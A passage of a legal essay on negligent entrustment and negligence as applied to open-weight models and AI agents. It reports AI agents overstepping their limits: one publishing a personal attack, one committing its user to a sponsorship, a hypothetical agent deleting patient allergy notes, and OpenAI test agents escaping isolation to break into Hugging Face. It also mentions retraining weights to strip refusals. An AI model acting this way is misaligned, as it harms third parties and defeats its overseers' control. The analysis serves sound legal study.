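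California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has a precedent against the third step. In *Bojorquez v. House of Toys* (1976), which Justice Fitzgerald quoted in his Michigan dissent, an appeals court refused to hold a shop and a distributor negligent for selling toy slingshots to children as a class. Every section 390 case the court had found, and every illustration in the Restatement, involved a particular person whom the seller allegedly knew to be unfit. The court left any ban to the legislature.

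### The exception for gun sellers

Congress described entrustment in much the same way in the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The Act bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over crimes that other people commit with them. Section 7903 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for negligent entrustment suits against sellers. The exception applies when a seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the person receiving the product is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and that person then does so.

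A plaintiff would struggle to satisfy that wording by identifying only a large group of people. Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide for lawyers bringing these cases, illustrates the exception with buyers who were drunk, mentally ill or buying for someone else. The Act also defines "seller" as an importer, a dealer or an ammunition business, and defines manufacturers separately, so a company that only makes guns seems to fall outside the exception.

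The Act would have blocked an ordinary negligence claim against Remington, so the Sandy Hook families had a strong reason to argue for a broad reading of negligent entrustment. The Act doesn't cover AI, so it doesn't prevent someone suing an AI developer from pleading ordinary negligence from the start. Palmer's limits on entrustment could still matter in an AI case, because he based them on Connecticut's common law and never had to apply the federal definition.

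### Ordinary negligence and the Hand formula

Engstrom and colleagues had urged the Connecticut court to follow Michigan and treat entrustment as a question of adequate precautions. They cited cases in which the supplier had not known who would end up with the item. In one, a cement company's employee got some powerful firecrackers, called cherry bombs, from his employer and gave one to a fifteen-year-old girl. She gave it to a six-year-old, and it exploded in the child's hand. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the company. Palmer answered that the employee had a history of horseplay with these explosives, so the company had reason to distrust the person it supplied, even though the firecracker then changed hands twice.

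The proposed approach suits open weights better without the word "entrustment". Its test is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if the precaution's burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose a million people download a model's weights, and each download is worth $200 to the downloader. Ten of them are misusers, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million harm. The expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $1 million. Withholding the weights would prevent that loss but cost $200 million in lost benefits, so reasonable care does not require withholding them. If the danger were instead a $10 trillion catastrophe with an overall chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion, five times the cost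 of withholding, and releasing the weights would be negligent.

The second answer depends on whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is above or below the break-even point of 1 in 50,000, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100 million and the release would be reasonable. A developer also couldn't pay $10 trillion in damages, so the threat of liability would deter it less than the formula implies.

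The calculation should also count only the harm that the release adds. If misusers could do the same damage with another model that is already online, withholding this one wouldn't prevent it. Suppose 90% of the $1 billion expected loss would exist without the release. The release then adds $100 million, which makes releasing the weights reasonable again. The benefits should be counted the same way, so if the other model is equally good, this one adds less than $200 in value for each user.

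A jury could also consider precautions other than withholding the weights. Suppose testing the model and filtering dangerous material out of its training data would cost $20 million and cut the added risk from $1 billion to $100 million. Skipping those steps would be negligent. A developer that took them could reasonably release the weights, because the remaining risk would be smaller than the benefit.

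None of these figures depends on who the ten misusers are. The calculation doesn't require the developer to have information suggesting that any particular downloader is dangerous, and it would be the same if all ten were strangers with clean records. This is ordinary negligence, and calling it entrustment only adds a requirement that the plaintiff probably can't meet.

Ramakrishnan also builds his case on negligence in general. He prefers it to alternatives such as strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, partly because negligence is more sensitive to benefits that go to people other than the developer. This matters a lot for open weights because developers usually give them away. In the first version of the example, strict liability would leave the developer with $1 million in expected damages and perhaps no revenue to cover them,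 so it might withhold weights whose benefits exceed their expected harm by $199 million. Under negligence, the users' benefits count in the developer's favour. But people hurt by a misuser after a reasonable release recover nothing from the developer, and the misuser may have no money.

Ramakrishnan treats open release as one of the areas where product liability has limited scope, which gives plaintiffs another reason to rely on negligence. In 2024 he and two co-authors had written a primer for RAND, a research organisation, on American tort liability for large-scale AI damage. They warned that developers face a significant risk of liability when third parties misuse their models, and that states may differ widely in how they treat such claims.

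### How weights differ from a car or a gun

OpenAI can close an account, but a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. This doesn't by itself defeat an entrustment claim, since section 390 covers sellers and donors, who also give up control of what they supply. A bigger difficulty is that weights, like accounts, aren't chattels, so a plaintiff would need section 308, which requires control. The developer has control only until it publishes the weights, so the plaintiff would have to argue that publishing them was the act of permission. In ordinary negligence, testing before release becomes more important because the developer can't recall the weights to correct a mistake.

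Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Blaming whoever removed the safeguards is a weak defence for the developer if the removal was predictable, as it now usually is. Levin applied the same principle to Joseph's shot, holding that a foreseeable act by someone else falls within the original risk. A careful developer should therefore test what the model can do without its safeguards. If the victim can find them, someone who removes the safeguards and advertises the result as a tool for crime is a much better defendant than the developer.

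The First Amendment may protect the publication of weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about posting encryption software online, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. The following year, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Weights look more like the DVD program, since people mostly download them to run them and nobody can read billions of parameters as a programmer reads source code. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them and check results, which a developer could cite in arguing for protection.

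The speech objection is strongest against the third step of the entrustment argument. Every widely read chemistry textbook probably reaches a few dangerous people, and its publisher knows this. A rule that made this knowledge enough for liability would apply to textbook publishers as well as model developers.

Developers can reduce the risk without ruling out open weights by releasing a model in stages. They might offer hosted access first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if no serious misuse appears. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. Staging delays the benefits and favours people with connections to the developer, but it produces evidence about misuse while the developer can still decide against full release. Vetting researchers resembles Levin's suggestion of selling slingshots through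 adults, because someone has to judge whether a particular person should have the weights or the slingshot.

That judgment would make an entrustment claim possible again. A developer that vets people for early access has chosen its recipients. If it sends the weights to someone it has reason to think is dangerous, the plaintiff no longer needs the third step. Publishing to everyone at once avoids that claim, so entrustment on its own would favour the less careful developer. Ordinary negligence corrects for this, because a jury could find that skipping the staged release was careless.

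## Giving an AI agent tools and autonomy

In the chatbot and open-weights cases, the AI is the instrument and a person misuses it. An AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps by using tools, can instead be the recipient. The instrument is then whatever a company gives the agent, such as access to its bank account, write access to a database or the freedom to act without approval.

None of these is a chattel, so a plaintiff would again rely on section 308 and have to show that the defendant had control. The supplier is usually the deployer, because it decides which systems the agent can reach and can cut off access at any time. The supplier can also be a user who gives a personal agent a credit card, or a developer that sells an agent with the tools already connected and no approval step.

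*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent whose operator let it find bugs in other people's software, propose fixes and write a blog. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that the agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The operator had not reviewed the post. In entrustment terms, the operator supplied the blog and the freedom to publish on it, and the maintainer is the injured third party. The claim is weakest on knowledge, since the operator may have had no reason to expect an attack. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds the same difficulty in British negligence law, because users can foresee the ordinary steps of a task they set but often not the harm an agent does along the way. This should change as the risks become better known.

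Another of Yao's cases falls outside entrustment. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. He was both the supplier and the victim, so his complaint is against whoever built an agent that could promise money without asking him.

No one seems to have argued in print, under the name of negligent entrustment, that an agent is itself an unfit recipient. Yao comes close, comparing the developer to a business that "equipped the contractor with dangerous tools" and set no limits on their use. Most other writers on AI agents start from employment law, product liability or negligence in general.

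### A coding agent with write access

A hypothetical company stores patient records for dental clinics. It tests a coding agent on a copy of its database, and in 6 of 200 test jobs the agent deletes records that nobody asked it to touch. The company gives the agent write access to the live records anyway. Some weeks later the agent deletes several hundred patients' allergy notes, and a dentist gives penicillin to one of those patients, who is severely allergic to it.

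The patient has a good claim against the company. It gave the agent access despite its own tests showing that the agent was unfit to have it, and those tests had identified the risk of lost records. Her injury is physical, so she avoids the difficulty Doe has with emotional and economic loss. The dentist perhaps should have asked about allergies, but a company that stores allergy notes can expect dentists to rely on them.

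A failure rate of 3% per job can still make harm "likely", because the company meant to run the agent many times. If failures are independent and as common as in the tests, the chance of at least one failure in 20 jobs is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, and in 100 jobs it is about 95%. This differs from the statistical argument that failed in the Sandy Hook case, which concerned a few dangerous buyers among many harmless ones. Here the same agent does every job, so the company has information about the particular recipient.

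If the tests had found nothing, the claim would probably fail, as it would against someone who lent a car to a friend with a clean record. If the company had run no tests, it could argue that it had no reason to know of the risk, and the patient would have to rely on the "should know" wording of section 308. She might have a better claim in ordinary negligence, because giving untested software power over medical records looks careless whatever the tests would have shown.

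The company had more options than a car owner, who mostly has to lend the car or refuse. It could have let the agent read the records but not change them, or had it work on a copy until an employee checked the result. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex already come with approval settings for risky operations, so the company could hardly call such limits impractical. If the job was to remove duplicate records, the agent needed permission to delete, but a daily backup would still have saved the allergy notes. Approval prompts are a weaker precaution than they look. Yao concedes that users may get used to them, and an employee who approves 300 requests a day probably isn't reading them.

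Suppose the developer had seen the same deletions in its own tests. If it told the company, the company had reason to know of the risk even without testing, and the developer has a decent defence. If it said nothing and the company did no testing, the developer is the better defendant, but the claim would most naturally be failure to warn, which belongs to product liability. A negligent entrustment claim against the developer would fit if it knew that this customer ignored warnings and supplied the agent anyway, because the company would then be the unfit recipient and the agent would again be the instrument.

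### Can software be a recipient?

The recipient in an entrustment case is a person, usually one who did something wrong. Texas courts require the plaintiff to prove that the driver was negligent. Software can't be negligent in the legal sense because it has no legal duties. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI as property, so nobody can sue it.

Cases about children largely answer the point about fault. Gray compared selling gunpowder to an eight-year-old with putting a razor in a baby's hand, and he can't have thought the baby would be negligent. The Restatement (Third) treats children under five as incapable of negligence, and section 390 lists youth first among the reasons a recipient may be unfit. If suppliers escaped liability when the recipient was too young to be at fault, they would benefit from choosing an especially unfit recipient.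 Cases about incompetent adults help less, because American courts generally hold adults with mental disabilities to the ordinary standard of care, so the recipient can usually be at fault.

But a baby is a person, and a court might refuse to extend the Restatement's wording to software. It could instead apply the law on animals. As Mukherjee and Chang point out, someone harmed by an animal sues the animal's owner or keeper. An owner who has reason to know that a dog is unusually dangerous for its kind is generally strictly liable for the harm that follows. Like negligent entrustment, this rule depends on what the defendant knew about one particular creature, but it doesn't require an instrument. It would also be harsher on the records company, because having taken careful precautions would not be a defense.

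An AI agent cannot be sued, which matters most when a court divides the damages. In *Ali v. Fisher*, the Tennessee court did not make the car's owner pay for the driver's share of the fault. If a jury put 60% of the fault for the lost allergy notes on the agent, the patient would never collect that 60%, so a court would have to divide the whole loss among the people and companies involved. California's AB 316 deals with part of this problem by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading the AI's autonomy as a defence. As Yao notes, the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

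The developer also differs from someone who lends a car because it trained the agent, and it may hear about failures from thousands of customers. A plaintiff will often do better to argue that the developer trained or tested the agent carelessly, but entrustment covers the separate mistake of giving an agent access that it is unfit to have. For example, an agent that deletes records in 3% of jobs may be acceptable if it works only on copies.

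Fitness is harder to judge in an agent than in a person. A friend who drives well to work will probably drive well to the beach, but an agent can write excellent code and still mishandle a database. Entrustment law can accommodate this because unfitness always depends on the instrument, and a careful driver may be unfit to use a rifle. Updates are harder to accommodate. A company that tested an agent in March may be running a different model in June, which makes the March results weaker evidence of what the company knew about the agent's fitness. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people should expect more of an agent in fields where it is more capable. That seems right as a standard for performance, but a supplier shouldn't treat skill in one field as evidence of fitness in another.

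### Employees and contractors

Vicarious liability would make the deployer pay for its agent's wrongs even if the deployer had been careful. Ramakrishnan objects to it partly because of what he calls the "baseline problem" with artificial negligence. An employer normally pays only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would need to decide what counts as carelessness in a machine. The answer could depend on whether the court compared the agent with a careful person or with other agents. An agent might make far fewer mistakes than a person but still make one that no person would make.

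Ramakrishnan also warns of a "remedial black-hole problem" with artificial agents. One possible cause is the rule that employers aren't liable for a "frolic", when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes. The victim can still sue a human employee, but not an AI agent.

Yao keeps the comparison with employment and fills the gap with developer liability. If an agent chooses a harmful means to the user's goal, Yao treats the user like someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent abandons the goal, Yao calls this a "computational frolic" and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect. Courts would distinguish the two cases by checking the agent's logs for a chain of subgoals and tool calls connecting the user's instruction to the harmful step.

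The contractor comparison awkwardly exposes a user who supervises every step to more liability than one who lets the agent work unsupervised, because the supervising user has more control. Under negligent entrustment, the careless act is giving an agent more freedom than it is known to be fit for. Yao partly avoids the problem in the case of the published attack with a test very close to entrustment, under which the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether the operator ignored warning signs.

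Negligent hiring is a closer fit. The records company made much the same mistake as the store manager in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), who hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries. Negligent supervision adds a duty to keep watching after the handover, which suits an agent that runs for weeks. *Governing AI Agents* notes that liability in agency law extends to how a principal selects, trains and oversees an agent, and argues for a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. One advantage of such a rule over entrustment is that the plaintiff needn't identify an instrument.

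Mukherjee and Chang propose keeping the existing doctrines and letting courts use an AI's observable features as evidence of human fault. Courts would treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal graph would link those features to the developer, the deployer and the user. This could help the dental patient show that somebody left out a check before deletion. It would be less useful for showing what the company knew, so she would still want the test results.

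Roman law offers a precedent for entrusting property to someone without legal personhood. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, the *peculium*. Creditors could recover from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the master had ordered the transaction. A similar cap might work for an AI agent's purchases, but it would work badly for injuries, which can cost far more than the agent's account holds.

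### The malfunction rule

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show what the defendant did wrong, but the defendant holds most of the evidence. Product liability has a rule for this problem. If a new car's steering fails on a straight road, a jury may infer a defect even though no engineer has found one. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would extend this inference to negligence. It would apply when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The plaintiff could then reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer.

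The dental patient could use this rule against the developer without seeing any test results, so the rule would weaken the developer's incentive not to investigate. The rule would help her less if the developer had disclosed the deletions, because the company could no longer legitimately expect the agent to leave records alone. Under negligent entrustment, that disclosure would instead strengthen her claim against the company.

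Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs only modest changes. On this view, AI agents largely resemble traditional products, and courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have done with different treatment. One proposed change is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Manufacturers are liable for those defects even when they have taken care, so the dental patient wouldn't need to prove that the developer knew of the defect. She would still have to trace the deletions to the training data, which could be very difficult. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI from people who are exposed to one unknowingly, such as hospital patients. The dental patient never chose the agent and had no say over its permissions, so it is hard to blame her for the risk.

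### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance law and Unfair Competition Law, and does not include a claim of negligent entrustment.

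The omission of an entrustment claim is weak evidence of whether one would work. Entrustment compensates an injured person, whereas the state wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A public nuisance claim fits that aim because it covers a continuing danger to the public. The unfair competition claim lets the state challenge OpenAI's safety assurances, which would be irrelevant in an entrustment case.

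Many of the state's allegations would still help a plaintiff pleading negligent entrustment. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed safeguards while testing them, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although only the incidents before the break-in would help show what the company knew at the time. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In an entrustment case, that response would come close to admitting that the risk was well known, though it may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement.

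Supply is the harder element to establish, because OpenAI did not give its agents access to Hugging Face and meant the test environment to keep them in. This looks more like leaving the keys in a car, or keeping a dangerous dog behind a bad fence, than like lending someone the car. A plaintiff could argue that the instrument supplied was the computing environment, or the freedom to run without close monitoring. Removing the safeguards fits poorly as the instrument, because it changed the recipients, the agents themselves, without giving them anything to use.

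It also matters when OpenAI knew that it had lost control of its agents. The company says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleges that the company already knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the nonprofit proves this, OpenAI may have had a duty to end the entrustment, as the supplier in *Casebolt* did.

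Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit instead alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused others to access them, in violation of California's computer crime law. The nonprofit cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Even if OpenAI can't blame them, the nonprofit still has to show what the company's staff knew to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

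Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would suit these facts better than entrustment does. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so a plaintiff could reach the jury without showing which precaution OpenAI neglected. Product liability is less promising because OpenAI was still testing these agents, and Ramakrishnan says product liability has limited scope for internal deployment. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, probably suffered economic losses, so it would also need courts to adopt the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for such losses.
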